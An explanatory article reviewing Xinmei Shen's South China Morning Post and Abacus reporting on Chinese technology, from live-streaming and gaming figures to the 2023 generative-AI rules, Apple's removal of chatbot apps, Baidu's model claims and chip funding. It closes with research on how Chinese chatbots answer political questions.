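# Xinmei Shen's reporting on Chinese AI chatbots and generative-AI regulation

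## Xinmei Shen's career and early reporting on Chinese technology

Xinmei Shen is a technology reporter who wrote for Abacus, a site about Chinese technology run by the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, and later for the SCMP itself. Shen's subjects have included live-streamed shopping, video games, data law and, from 2023, Chinese chatbots and their regulation. Shen writes news rather than opinion, and a typical story reports what a regulator, company or research firm has just announced and adds some recent history.

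Chatbots are a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. They run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A chatbot writes a new answer to each request, so its operator cannot review every answer before the user sees it. This is a problem in China, where the state holds internet companies responsible for what appears on their services.

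The two most relevant Chinese authorities here are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The CAC, the internet regulator, polices online content and leads on regulating generative AI, including through the Interim Measures of 2023, China's rules for generative-AI services offered to the public. MIIT licenses internet and telecoms services, and the lack of such a licence was the issue when Apple removed chatbot apps from its Chinese store that summer. Both had appeared in SCMP technology coverage well before chatbots drew wide interest.

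### From Abacus to the SCMP newsroom

The SCMP dates from 1903, according to *South China Morning Post*, a profile by the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. Abacus's entry for a 2018 digital-media award described it as a start-up inside the SCMP, launched in February 2018 with an editorial team of seven. Its editor, Ravi Hiranand, had spent 14 years at CNN International, according to WAN-IFRA's *Ravi Hiranand*. Abacus wrote for readers outside China. "Gone are the days when every Chinese trend had a Western counterpart," Hiranand said at the launch, which Barclay covered for the SCMP in *The Post launches Abacus*. The award entry also gave a commercial reason, citing SCMP research that found Chinese tech made up only about 5 per cent of Western tech media's coverage. To fill that gap, Abacus published gadget reviews, company histories and explainers on topics such as QR codes.

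Shen's byline appeared on an Abacus brief about cartoon singers in May 2020 and on an SCMP report about industry revenues by June 2022. Shen moved to the main newsroom between those dates, but the exact date is unclear. It is also unclear whether Shen still reports for the SCMP in 2026.

Abacus faded as a separate title. In the web feed of the South China Morning Post's *Abacus* section, the items from 2021 onwards are mostly general business stories on topics such as Samsung's profits and solar panels, and the newest is from January 2023. The SCMP's technology desk had somewhat different priorities from the old site. Its editor, Zhou Xin, said in Telum Media's *Telum Talks To... Zhou Xin, Technology Editor, South China Morning Post* that one of its three main areas of coverage was how changing regulation and policy affect China's technology industry and its investors. Shen's later stories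 on data law and platform inspections closely match that area.

### Alibaba as owner

Alibaba, the e-commerce group founded by Jack Ma, owned the SCMP during this early reporting. Shen named Alibaba as the owner in stories from 2020 and May 2023, and Nikkei Asia listed the newspaper among Alibaba's media assets in April 2021. It is unconfirmed whether Alibaba still owns the newspaper as of December 2026.

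Alibaba's ownership of the SCMP creates an unusually direct conflict of interest for a reporter covering AI. Alibaba develops its own LLMs and invests in AI start-ups, including Moonshot, so an SCMP story about a new chatbot may concern the owner's product, a competitor's product or a company in which the owner holds shares. Alibaba also has reasons to worry about how its newspaper covers regulators, because its media power has irritated Beijing, as the Nikkei Asia article reported.

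The SCMP discloses Alibaba's ownership in its stories. Abacus did this with a full sentence in brackets, which said that the site was a unit of the SCMP and that Alibaba owned the SCMP. The later newspaper stories use only a few words, "Post owner Alibaba Group Holding", when they mention the company. Readers can learn from either form that the owner has an interest, but not how large it is or how editors handle it. Shen's early stories show no sign that Alibaba interfered with them, though interference would be unlikely to show in a finished article.

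### Figures from research firms

The earliest of the stories appeared in Abacus in April 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home. It covered shopping through live video, where a host demonstrates goods and viewers buy them in the app. KrASIA's *Shopping in livestreaming apps is booming in China* is a syndicated copy with no visible byline, but the headline index texxr credits the story to Shen.

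The article opened with a Shanghai shopping mall that streamed for 12 hours a day over three days in March and drew 130,000 viewers. But it based its claim of a boom on figures from iiMedia, a Chinese market-research firm, which put live-streamed sales at 433 billion yuan (US$61 billion) in 2019 and projected 916 billion yuan for 2020.

The 2019 figure holds up fairly well. Caixin's *In Depth* (2020) reported in July that the consulting firm Bain & Co estimated more than 400 billion yuan for the same year. The projection is less certain. In China Daily, Cheng (2020), in *Livestreaming bringing online sales to life*, cited iiMedia for 961 billion yuan, a rise of more than 121 per cent. A rise of that size from 433 billion gives roughly 960 billion, not 916 billion. Either iiMedia changed its forecast or somebody swapped two digits. If it was a mistake, Shen was not the only one to repeat it.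 Borak's *Live streaming e-commerce is booming in China after the Covid-19 pandemic*, also written for Abacus, gives the dollar equivalent of the lower number, US$129 billion, also citing iiMedia.

The article cited a China Consumer Association survey of 5,333 users to show which app was winning. Seventy per cent used Taobao, which belongs to Alibaba, 57.8 per cent used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and 41 per cent used Kuaishou. The shares total far more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently name several apps. The survey measured how many people used each app, not how much they spent there, so it is weak support for the description of Taobao in KrASIA's copy as "the biggest livestreaming shopping site".

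Taobao said the number of merchants trying live-streaming for the first time rose 719 per cent between January and February, a roughly eightfold increase. The company gave no starting count, so this flattering figure could not be checked. Taobao and the publication had the same owner, which the article disclosed on the next line. The article also included evidence from outside the company. According to the data firm QuestMobile, live-streaming rose from 24 to 28.2 per cent of Douyin's traffic over the same two months. Nearly 40 per cent of people in the consumer survey had run into problems, most often exaggerated or false marketing.

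A month later, *Virtual anime idols join China's live streaming ecommerce craze* described an hour-long broadcast on Tmall, another Alibaba marketplace, in which two animated pop stars helped a human host sell contact lenses and electric cookers. Shen wrote that the broadcast "reportedly" drew 2.7 million viewers and that it was not clear how many products it had sold. Shen compared the audience with the 48 million people who had watched the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao's stream the month before, which made US$15 million in sales. Tmall would have been unlikely to include that comparison in a press release. The brief is only a few paragraphs long, but it shows two habits that recur in Shen's SCMP work. Shen uses "reportedly" for second-hand facts and states plainly what the source leaves out.

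Shen's June 2022 story *Chinese video gaming revenue falls in May, a third month of decline* relies even more heavily on a single firm. Nearly all its figures come from a monthly report by Gamma Data, which tracks the Chinese games market. Revenue in May was 22.9 billion yuan (US$3.4 billion), down 6.74 per cent on a year earlier. Mobile games brought in 16.6 billion yuan of that, down 10.85 per cent.

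Shen wrote that mobile games were the main cause of the fall, which understates their role. Based on the percentages, mobile revenue fell by about 2 billion yuan over the year, while revenue for the whole industry fell by about 1.7 billion, so revenue from everything other than mobile must have grown a little.

The article linked the decline to a slowing economy, Covid-19 controls and the after-effects of an eight-month freeze on licences for new games, which had ended in April. Gamma Data cited weaker takings from the big titles and a "lacklustre performance" by new ones. All of these explanations are plausible, but a monthly total cannot show how much each contributed. Shen also reported that industry revenue had still risen 3.17 per cent over the first quarter as a whole, which puts the headline's third month of decline in proportion.

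Other coverage does not independently confirm the figures. Xinhua's *Revenue of China's mobile gaming industry down nearly 11 pct in May* (2022) gives the same percentages to two decimal places and attributes them to CNG, a name also used for Gamma Data's research. Germany's trade-promotion agency, GTAI, cited the SCMP when it told exporters that Chinese game revenue had dropped 19 per cent in the third quarter of 2022, and the SCMP had cited CNG.

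The numbers are not necessarily wrong, but they are estimates, and even a single firm's estimates can vary. Sensor Tower, which tracks spending in app stores, put first-quarter 2022 revenue for the game PUBG Mobile at US$643 million in data reported by PocketGamer.biz and at US$650 million on its own site. A gap of about 1 per cent makes little difference to a fall of 11 per cent, but it would matter for the month-on-month drop of 0.31 per cent from April in Shen's story.

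### Notices from the state

Government documents raise a different difficulty, because nobody has to estimate what they contain, but an announcement doesn't show what will happen next. A search found no copy of Shen's late-2021 story on the plan to make China a robotics hub by 2025, so the story's figures and the document behind it remain unchecked.

In December 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that China would strictly review data processing, cross-border data transfers, and mergers and acquisitions involving foreign capital where these could affect national security. Texxr lists a headline with the same wording under Shen's name. The reviews were part of a set of guidelines from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, which are among the highest authorities in Chinese policy. The guidelines also aimed to build a domestic data market and,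 as Tech Wire Asia's *As China imposes stricter data reviews rules, here’s what it comprises* explained, divided rights over data into three kinds: the right to hold it, to process and use it, and to manage products made from it.

High-level guidelines like those from December are good evidence of what the leadership wants, but much weaker evidence of what a company must do, because they leave the procedures to ministries. The December guidelines announced a strict review but did not specify who would conduct it or how. *China’s industry ministry gives itself more power over data transfers*, by another SCMP reporter, Feng, covers a more specific draft MIIT regulation, under which owners of data would need the ministry's approval before passing it to foreign law-enforcement agencies for industry, telecoms and radio.

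In May 2023 Shen covered a CAC action against DouYu, a Nasdaq-listed company based in Wuhan that runs a video game livestreaming platform. Its backers include Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals. The CAC posted a brief notice on WeChat on the evening of 8 May, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry confirms. Shen reported in *China begins on-site inspection* that, according to the notice, the regulator had told its Hubei branch to station a working group at DouYu for a month to oversee the correction of "serious" problems, including pornography.

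Shen called the inspection rare and noted that the CAC had not elaborated. DouYu did not immediately reply to a request for comment, which Shen had sent outside office hours. Shen also reported that DouYu's shares had fallen as much as 15 per cent before the market opened, and placed the inspection in the context of the crackdown on games that began in 2021 and had recently eased. The story mentions Alibaba only in a list of companies with newly approved games, and includes the disclosure there.

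A notice like this one establishes that the inspection was happening, how long it would last and what the regulator alleged. It does not show how much pornography was on DouYu, and Shen did not claim to know. The company responded a day later, too late for the story. DouYu (2023) confirmed the one-month inspection, promised full cooperation and announced an internal review of its content monitoring, but it referred only to "certain alleged violations" of content rules, leaving the accusation untested.

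## Reporting the first rules for Chinese chatbots in 2023

In April 2023, less than five months after the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. They were China's first rules written specifically for the technology. The comment period ended on 10 May, two days after the CAC announced its inspection of DouYu, and the final version, the Interim Measures, followed in July. Shen's traceable work on these events consists of two podcast episodes and a news report about Apple's app store. Other writers picked up only the Apple report, and some repeated it inaccurately.

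### The race after ChatGPT

ChatGPT was not officially available in China, but people there found ways to use it. Ben Jiang, who wrote several of the SCMP's early stories on the subject, reported in *OpenAI's latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy* that signing up required a foreign phone number. The authorities soon closed off some of the easier ways to reach it. Citing Nikkei Asia, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that by February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, to keep ChatGPT off their platforms.

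This left a large market open to Chinese companies. The search company Baidu announced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 7 February. Baidu had not finished testing the bot internally, but said more than a hundred companies already wanted to build it into their services, Jiang reported in *ChatGPT in China*. At the launch on 16 March, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, spoke for about 30 minutes over slides and recorded clips, with no live demonstration, and Baidu's shares fell in Hong Kong, according to Feng and Pan (2023) in *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*.

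Alibaba announced its model, Tongyi Qianwen, in April. *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China's Race in Artificial Intelligence* (Shan and Chua, 2023) found that by early May almost all of China's major technology companies had said they would launch something similar. Most of these products had only been announced. Baidu released its first version only to selected users, and in mid-July Fortune (2023) reported that neither Baidu nor Alibaba had opened its tools to the general public. Experts thought the companies were waiting for the final rules.

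No article by Shen on the race itself has turned up. Shen did interview Jiang and Coco Feng for the South China Morning Post podcast episode *China, ChatGPT and the new AI tech revolution*, which the newspaper summarised as a conversation about the "gold rush", the effect of Chinese censorship and the extra difficulty of building AI that works in Chinese. Because Shen was the interviewer, the views on those points in the episode are more likely to be Feng's and Jiang's than Shen's.

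### The April draft and the podcast

The CAC published its draft on 11 April, the same day that Alibaba announced Tongyi Qianwen, as Hong Kong Free Press (2023) noted. Companies would have to prevent discrimination, false information and violations of privacy or intellectual property. Their products would have to reflect "core socialist values" and could not produce content calling for the overthrow of the state. Every product would need to pass a CAC security assessment before the public could use it. The regulator took that procedure from a 2018 regulation on online services that can influence public opinion, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's internet watchdog proposes rules, security assessment for AI tools*.

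Zhang, then at the University of Hong Kong, told the newspaper that Chinese internet companies already faced such content requirements and that the draft would not add "too onerous a burden". But the draft would also make chatbot operators responsible for text their models produced, not only for what users posted. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, specialists drew attention to this responsibility and to the strict duties over training data.

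Shen discussed the draft rules on the South China Morning Post (SCMP) podcast *Inside China*, in an episode presented by Holly Chik. The SCMP described Shen's part as an analysis of the draft and its likely effect on the chatbot industry. No transcript has turned up, so it is not known whether Shen expected the draft to hold companies back or to change before it became final. The SCMP's news story on the draft has no visible byline, and its long feature on the subject is by Jane Cai, so neither can be credited to Shen.

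The episode's other guest was Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, who compared how China, the United States and Europe regulate AI and discussed whether they might cooperate. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) argued that in 2021 and 2022 China became the first country to bring in detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI, and that face-swap apps, investigative journalism and companies' own policy ideas had all shaped those rules.

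One set of those earlier rules, the deep synthesis provisions, became important to Shen's Apple story. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023 and cover services that use algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. The CAC, MIIT and the police ministry wrote them mainly with deepfakes in mind, but the definition is broad enough to include chatbots. Chinese chatbots were therefore already regulated while the CAC was still collecting comments on its April draft.

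### What changed by July

Seven government bodies, led by the CAC, issued the Interim Measures in July, to take effect on 15 August. The final text was noticeably softer than the draft. The comparisons in the table come mainly from Zhang and from Jing Xuan Teng, who reported on the rules for the news agency AFP.

| | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services for the public, with no separate treatment of business services | Services for the public only; research and internal business uses are exempt |
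| Content | Providers must ensure that output is true and accurate, and retrain a model within three months if it produces illegal content | Providers must take suitable measures against false or harmful output; no three-month deadline |
| Training data | Must be truthful, accurate and objective | Must come from lawful sources; providers must take suitable measures to improve its quality |
| Security assessment | Every service open to the public | Only services able to influence public opinion |
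| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan (US$13,824) | Warnings or suspension; heavier penalties only for breaking other laws |

The change to the content duties probably mattered most. Under the April draft, a provider would have broken the rules whenever its model stated something false, however careful the company had been. LLMs make false statements unpredictably, so no company could have been confident of complying. Zhang reads the final wording as closer to a negligence standard, under which a provider is at fault only if it failed to take reasonable care. Retraining a large model to meet the draft's three-month deadline would also have been expensive.

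Some of the other changes were smaller than they look. The draft already covered services "provided to the public in mainland China", as the law blog Inside Privacy (2023) pointed out, although it did not separate consumer products from business ones. The security assessment now applied only to services that could influence public opinion, but a chatbot that anyone can ask about politics is an obvious candidate. The final rules dropped a fine of about US$14,000, which would have mattered little to Baidu, but kept the power to suspend its chatbot, which would have hurt the company far more.

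Most explanations for the softer text begin with competition. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, whom Teng quoted, wrote that many of the strictest controls had given way to promoting the AI industry, which he said might mean Beijing believed it was in an AI race. Zhang also cites the state of China's economy. Youth unemployment had passed 20 per cent in June 2023, and a crackdown between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than US$1 trillion off the value of large technology companies. In Zhang's account, the Interim Measures were a signal to investors that officials who favoured development had prevailed over those who wanted tighter control.

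That account fits the changes, but Zhang seems to infer the struggle inside the government largely from them. It also fits a little awkwardly with what Zhang told the SCMP in April, because if companies could live with the draft, relaxing it was a weaker signal. That remark, however, was about content moderation, not the retraining deadline or the data standards. A more ordinary explanation is that the consultation worked. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Zeng, 2023) records that companies and lawyers made their objections public before the comment period closed. The regulator then removed several of the most burdensome provisions.

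The revision did not mean that the government had relaxed censorship. The final rules kept the duty to uphold socialist values, although they made it easier to comply with. Qiheng Chen judged in The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* that the rules' main purpose was still control. Michael Caster of the free-speech group Article 19 predicted in Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store* that the Communist Party would use them for censorship and surveillance.

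### Apple removes more than a hundred apps

On Tuesday 1 August, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps with ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store. Shen reported the removal the same day in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. The article also mentions an event on Wednesday morning, so the SCMP must have updated it after publication.

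Shen had three main pieces of evidence. The first was data from Qimai, a company that tracks Chinese app stores, showing that the apps had all disappeared on Tuesday. They included ChatGAi Plus, which had been ninth on the chart of paid apps until that afternoon, and Spark, a chatbot app that the Chinese company iFlytek had launched with much publicity on 29 June. Such data is good evidence that an app has gone and roughly when, but it doesn't show why.

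Shen took the reason from a screenshot that Zhenlu Zuo, the developer of an app called OpenCat, had posted on X. It showed Apple's notice to Zuo that it was removing OpenCat for including "content that is illegal in China". Apple referred to tighter regulation of deep synthesis and generative AI, and urged developers to comply with the deep synthesis provisions, including by getting a licence from MIIT.

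Apple therefore cited as its legal basis rules that had been in force for almost seven months. *Apple Pulls 100+ Generative AI Apps from Chinese App Store* (2023), on Voicebot.ai, quotes more of the notice, and the regulation Apple names there is also the one on deep synthesis. The Interim Measures may still have affected the timing, since Apple mentioned that rules on generative AI were tightening, but they could not yet have made any app illegal.

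MIIT issued a separate notice on 4 August requiring every mobile app in China to file with the ministry by the end of March 2024, as the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Mobile Apps Seeking to Operate in China Must Conduct Filings* (2023) explained. This requirement is different from the licence in Apple's notice, though the two are easy to confuse. MIIT announced it three days after the removals.

A notice to one developer is also weak evidence of why a hundred apps were removed. Gizmodo quoted another line in which Apple told Zuo that OpenCat was "associated with ChatGPT", which lacked the permits to operate in China. That would explain removing an app that gives users access to ChatGPT, but not removing Spark, which runs on iFlytek's own model.

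Shen cited iFlytek's statement on a platform for investors that Spark had gone through an update. Shen also reported that the app was back in the store on Wednesday morning, but did not claim that the update had solved whatever the problem was. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported that Spark was missing for 12 hours. iFlytek seems unlikely to have obtained a ministry licence overnight, so either it already had one or Apple objected to something else about Spark.

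TechNode relayed a possible explanation from the Chinese outlet China Star Market, in which a source close to regulators blamed the removals on how the apps collected and used data. An update could plausibly fix that problem. But the same source expected the apps to take "a long time" to return, which was wrong for Spark. TechNode also found that Baidu's Ernie Bot was still in the store, although only people with an invitation code could use it. Baidu did not yet have permission to open the bot to everyone, so lacking that permission was evidently not enough to get an app removed.

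### How others used the report

The Apple news site 9to5Mac stayed close to Shen's article, repeating the Qimai data and a passage on the seven regulators behind the new rules. Other outlets made small changes. AppleInsider's *Apple removes over 100 ChatGPT-like apps from China's App Store* (2023) described the notice as "seen by the publication", which suggests that Apple's message had reached the SCMP privately, although Shen had attributed it to a public screenshot. w.media's *Apple Removes ChatGPT-style Apps from Chinese App Store* (2023) changed "more than a hundred" to "about 100" and ChatGAi Plus to "ChatGPTGAi Plus".

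A more important change was that some coverage presented the new regulation as the cause of the removals. Shen wrote that Apple had removed the apps "as" the regulation was about to take effect, without saying that one caused the other. The SCMP's headline did the same, and readers understandably took it as an explanation. iMore's *Apple pulls ChatGPT-like apps from Chinese App Store* tied the removals to the coming law. Coverage that did not depend on Shen also made this link. JW Insights' *Multiple AIGC applications are removed from Apple App Store in China*, relaying the site Pandaily, called the Interim Measures the main reason. Gizmodo wrote that Apple had found ChatGPT unlicensed "under the new guidelines", though the notice it quoted did not mention them.

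Zhang's legal article, which Columbia Law School hosts, also cites Shen's report in a footnote for the statement that Apple "was ordered to remove a hundred generative AI chatbot apps". Shen reported that Apple removed the apps and cited Chinese law, but did not mention an order from any authority. Shen's evidence does not show whether a regulator told Apple to remove the apps or Apple chose to do so to avoid legal risk.

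Zhang may still be right. According to TechNode, Apple's notice said the removal was "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". If that wording is accurate, it directly supports Zhang's statement, and TechNode would have been the better source to cite. Shen, Voicebot.ai and Gizmodo did not quote this phrase, though each quoted only part of the notice. The wording also leaves unclear which authority gave the orders and whether they named particular apps. Apple did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

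There is firmer evidence of a government order in a later case. *Apple removes Meta-owned WhatsApp and Threads from its China app store* (Gurman and Zheng, 2024) reports that Apple removed the two apps in April 2024. In a public statement quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024), Apple said that the CAC had "ordered the removal of these apps" on national security grounds. No comparable statement from Apple about the chatbot apps has emerged, so the safest description is that Apple removed them in August 2023 citing Chinese law, possibly on government orders.

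Zhang's article also cites a September 2021 story by Shen and Tracy Qu about China's crackdown on recommendation algorithms. Zhang uses it to support the point that officials feared such algorithms could sway political debate. Shen had thus been covering algorithm regulation for more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

### The first approvals

The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, and the first approvals followed about two weeks later. Jiang, rather than Shen, covered them in *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public*. Jiang reported that Baidu, the established AI company SenseTime, and the start-ups Zhipu AI and Baichuan had announced in separate statements on 31 August that their chatbots were open to the public. A TechNode headline from the same day put the number of companies with permission at 11. Alibaba, the SCMP's owner, was not among the four that Jiang named.

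The decisions that the press called approvals were formally model registrations. To register, a company files details of its service with the CAC and completes a security assessment. Foreign companies' products must be registered too. The CAC registered Apple's own AI features only in July 2026, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT (2026), which cited Reuters.

Baidu immediately dropped the invitation codes and added a button to its search page that opened a chat with Ernie Bot. Robin Li said that feedback from many more users would help improve the underlying model. Jiang spoke to one user in Guangzhou, an employee of a state-run telecoms company who wanted the bot to draw pictures for presentations. Other people told Jiang they were content to keep using ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which gets around China's internet controls.

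## AI companies, chip funding and content controls from 2024

After the first chatbots opened to the public in August 2023, Chinese AI companies needed data, money and chips to improve them. Three SCMP articles with Shen's byline from this later period cover a government data plan for 2024 to 2026, a mid-2024 report on venture capital, and two models that Baidu released in March 2025. No articles by Shen from after that month have turned up.

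### More data for training

Beijing created the National Data Administration (NDA) to put the country's data to economic use. Shen's *China unveils 3-year ‘data action plan’ as Beijing seeks to boost growth* reported that by 2026 the agency wanted more than 300 "representative" uses of data. It also wanted the data industry to grow by 20 per cent every year, which compounds to about 73 per cent over three years. The first target is soft, since officials can decide which uses count as representative.

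The part of the plan relevant to chatbot developers concerned training data. Research institutions and leading companies would build industry-specific databases that developers could use to train LLMs. Shen also reported the obstacles the agency listed, including low-quality data and poor channels for sharing it.

Shen attributed the plan to the National Data Administration, but the English translation of the *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* also lists the CAC and MIIT among its authors. The CAC had just made chatbot providers responsible, under the Interim Measures, for the lawfulness of their training data, and it was now also helping to increase the supply of that data.

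The plan ends at the end of 2026. In June, NDA official Luan Jie told a press conference that China had made significant progress, according to Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026). This is the agency's assessment of its own plan, so it is limited evidence of progress.

### Baidu's claims about Ernie

Baidu released Ernie 4.5 and Ernie X1 on 16 March 2025 (Bloomberg, *Baidu releases reasoning AI model to take on DeepSeek*, 2025). Ernie 4.5 handles images, audio and video as well as text. X1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Baidu was competing mainly with DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose own reasoning model, R1, had attracted widespread attention that January.

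In *Baidu launches new AI models, touts superiority to DeepSeek, OpenAI on benchmarks*, Shen takes nearly all the performance claims from a statement Baidu posted on WeChat and attributes them to the company. Baidu said that Ernie 4.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that involved images and other media. It also said that the model beat DeepSeek V3 on several text benchmarks and roughly matched GPT-4.5 on text. A company that chooses which benchmarks to publish can usually find some that its model wins, so winning several is weak evidence that the model is better overall.

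The evidence for X1 was even weaker. Baidu said that it performed "on par with DeepSeek R1 at only half the price", but Shen pointed out that the company had given no benchmark results for it. She reported that business customers would pay 2 yuan (US$0.28) per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and 8 yuan per million of output. Customers could compare prices on the day of the launch, but they would have had to run their own tests to compare the models' performance.

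One sentence in the article goes beyond Baidu's statement by describing Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as "galloping ahead" in winning users for their models. The sentence gives no usage figures and cites no source for the judgment, and Alibaba owned the newspaper when Shen covered chatbots in 2023. The description may well be accurate, but it is more favourable to Alibaba than the sourcing supports.

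### The start-ups

No story by Shen devoted to DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or MiniMax has turned up. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology*, a web feed of stories about Zhipu and its competitors, lists 28 articles from August 2025 to May 2026, none by Shen. Most are by Vincent Chow, Ben Jiang and Minxiao Chang.

Jiang also wrote two stories from 2024 that readers could easily mistake for Shen's. One, *Hello, Jarvis?*, covered Zhixiaobao, an assistant app from Ant Group. Users could order meals, hail taxis and book tickets by typing or talking to it, according to Ant Group (2024). Caixin's *Ant Revamps Alipay With AI Assistant in Biggest App Overhaul* (2026) reported that Ant had since put a newer assistant, Abao, inside its payment app Alipay and was still testing it with invited users in June 2026.

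The other story, Jiang's *Hot Chinese AI start-up Moonshot in talks for new funding*, reported that investors were about to value Moonshot at more than US$3 billion. Jiang's source was an unnamed investor at a fund that had already backed the company and so stood to gain from a high valuation. Alibaba had led the previous round, and the article carried the usual disclosure.

These companies have grown enormously since then. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Caixin (2026) reported that Zhipu's market value reached HK$1 trillion (about US$128 billion) on 22 June, more than a thousand times its 2025 revenue of US$104.8 million (Fortune, 2026). Its shares fell almost 30 per cent in one day in July, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot is still private. According to the investor-research site Sacra, investors reportedly valued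 it at about US$50 billion in October, and it plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. In April, DeepSeek launched its V4 models, which it designed to run well on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

### Chip funding in 2023 and 2024

In *Semiconductor, AI firms dominate venture capital deals in China amid government push*, Shen reported figures from Preqin, a research firm that tracks private investment. China accounted for 90 per cent of the world's venture capital in chips in 2023, or US$22.2 billion, up from US$9.5 billion in 2022. In the first half of 2024, the figure was US$1.6 billion across 128 deals.

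Three very large deals explain the jump in 2023. Changxin Xinqiao Memory Technologies raised US$5.4 billion, Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor US$4 billion and Hua Hong Chengdu US$3.2 billion. Shen gave their combined share as half of the year's total, but they add up to US$12.6 billion, which is nearer 57 per cent. Without them, 2023 comes to US$9.6 billion, almost exactly the total for 2022. (The 2022 figure may contain some very large deals of its own, so the two years are not strictly comparable.)

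In all three cases, city authorities led the investment together with Sino IC Capital, which manages a state-backed chip fund known as the Big Fund. These deals look much more like industrial policy than the usual venture capital, in which private money goes into young, risky companies. Shen reported that state-backed investors had joined about 60 of China's 100 largest venture deals since 2021, twice as many as between 2017 and 2020.

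The 90 per cent share is less certain. If US$22.2 billion was 90 per cent of the world total, all other countries combined raised only about US$2.5 billion. Quartz reported that PitchBook, another research firm, put China's share of funding for chip start-ups in 2023 at 75 per cent and the US share at 11 per cent. China is far ahead on either estimate, but the rest of the world's share is 10 per cent in one and 25 per cent in the other.

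The gap probably comes from what each firm counts. PitchBook includes start-ups that design or make chips and those that supply production equipment. S&P Global, which tracks private equity as well as venture capital, puts a deal of more than US$7 billion for Yangtze Memory Technologies at the top of its list for 2023. That is more than any of the three deals in Shen's article, so Preqin must have classified it differently, dated it to another year or missed it. It is also unclear whether the US$22.2 billion includes Taiwan, which has a huge chip industry. Preqin's *Greater China VC mega deals driven by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a press release that evidently accompanied the same report, defines its region as mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but gives no total for chips.

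The drop in fundraising in 2024 looks real, though its size is uncertain. At the 2023 rate, excluding the three giant deals, half a year of fundraising would have totalled about US$4.8 billion, three times what Preqin found. But Preqin dated its press release 26 June, so it may have missed deals at the end of the half-year, and one more state-led factory investment could have changed the total substantially. The data supports little more than Shen's statement that fundraising "appears to have slowed".

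### Why the figures do not measure export controls

The United States introduced its export controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, and Chinese chip funding more than doubled the following year. Quartz wrote that China had made chips a priority "in the wake of" tighter controls. The controls may partly explain the increase, since a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them.

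But funding then collapsed while the controls were still in force. If the controls caused the rise, something else must explain the fall, and that factor could also have affected funding in 2023. Hua Hong Grace raised its US$4 billion in January 2023, three months after the controls began, but a deal of that size with a city government had probably been in preparation since before they took effect.

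Funding from foreign investors for companies in Greater China fell from US$67 billion in 2021 to US$19 billion in 2023, according to Preqin. It blamed higher interest rates and political tension, and noted that investors were struggling to sell their stakes. Washington was also restricting American investment in Chinese technology, a separate policy from export controls, which limit what companies may sell to China. The value of Chinese funding rounds with US venture investors fell 52 per cent in 2023, which S&P Global (2024) linked to the investment limits. Preqin's chip total reflects all these factors as well as Beijing's own industrial policy, so it cannot show the effect of each one.

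The money raised also doesn't show whether the controls worked. They were meant to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, so better evidence would be which chips China can make and what its AI companies can do with them. By 2026, Chinese companies had found ways around the controls but still did not have enough chips. The food-delivery company Meituan had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese chips, which the analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) nobody could have imagined when the controls began. Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. But Chow, who covered the announcement for the SCMP, reported nine days later that Zhipu was limiting new customers for its coding service because it was short of computing power.

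### Testing what chatbots will say

Shen's last traceable pieces on content controls for chatbots, the podcast on the draft rules and the report on Apple's app store, date from 2023. They covered what the rules required, and researchers have since measured how the chatbots behave.

Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University published the most systematic test in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2026. They put 145 political questions, in Chinese and English, to four Chinese models and five Western ones, according to *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions Far More Than Western* (2026). The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, gave shorter replies and made more factual errors. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22 per cent of the time, compared with at most 10 per cent for any Western model.

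Political sensitivity explains at least part of the difference between the Chinese and foreign models that Pan and Xu tested. Thirty of their questions were on less sensitive subjects, which the Chinese government allows people to discuss or on which it has publicised its own position. Pan and Xu picked these by judgment and then confirmed through Baidu's search engine that information was available. The gap between Chinese and foreign models narrowed on these questions. If the Chinese models were simply worse, or their makers had put little effort into politics, the models should have done badly on these questions too.

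Language is another possible explanation. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, though Pan and Xu found that where a model came from mattered more. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found two Western models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in Nature found evidence that Chinese state media gets into training data. Some of the slant may therefore come from the Chinese text that models learn from, without any developer intending it.

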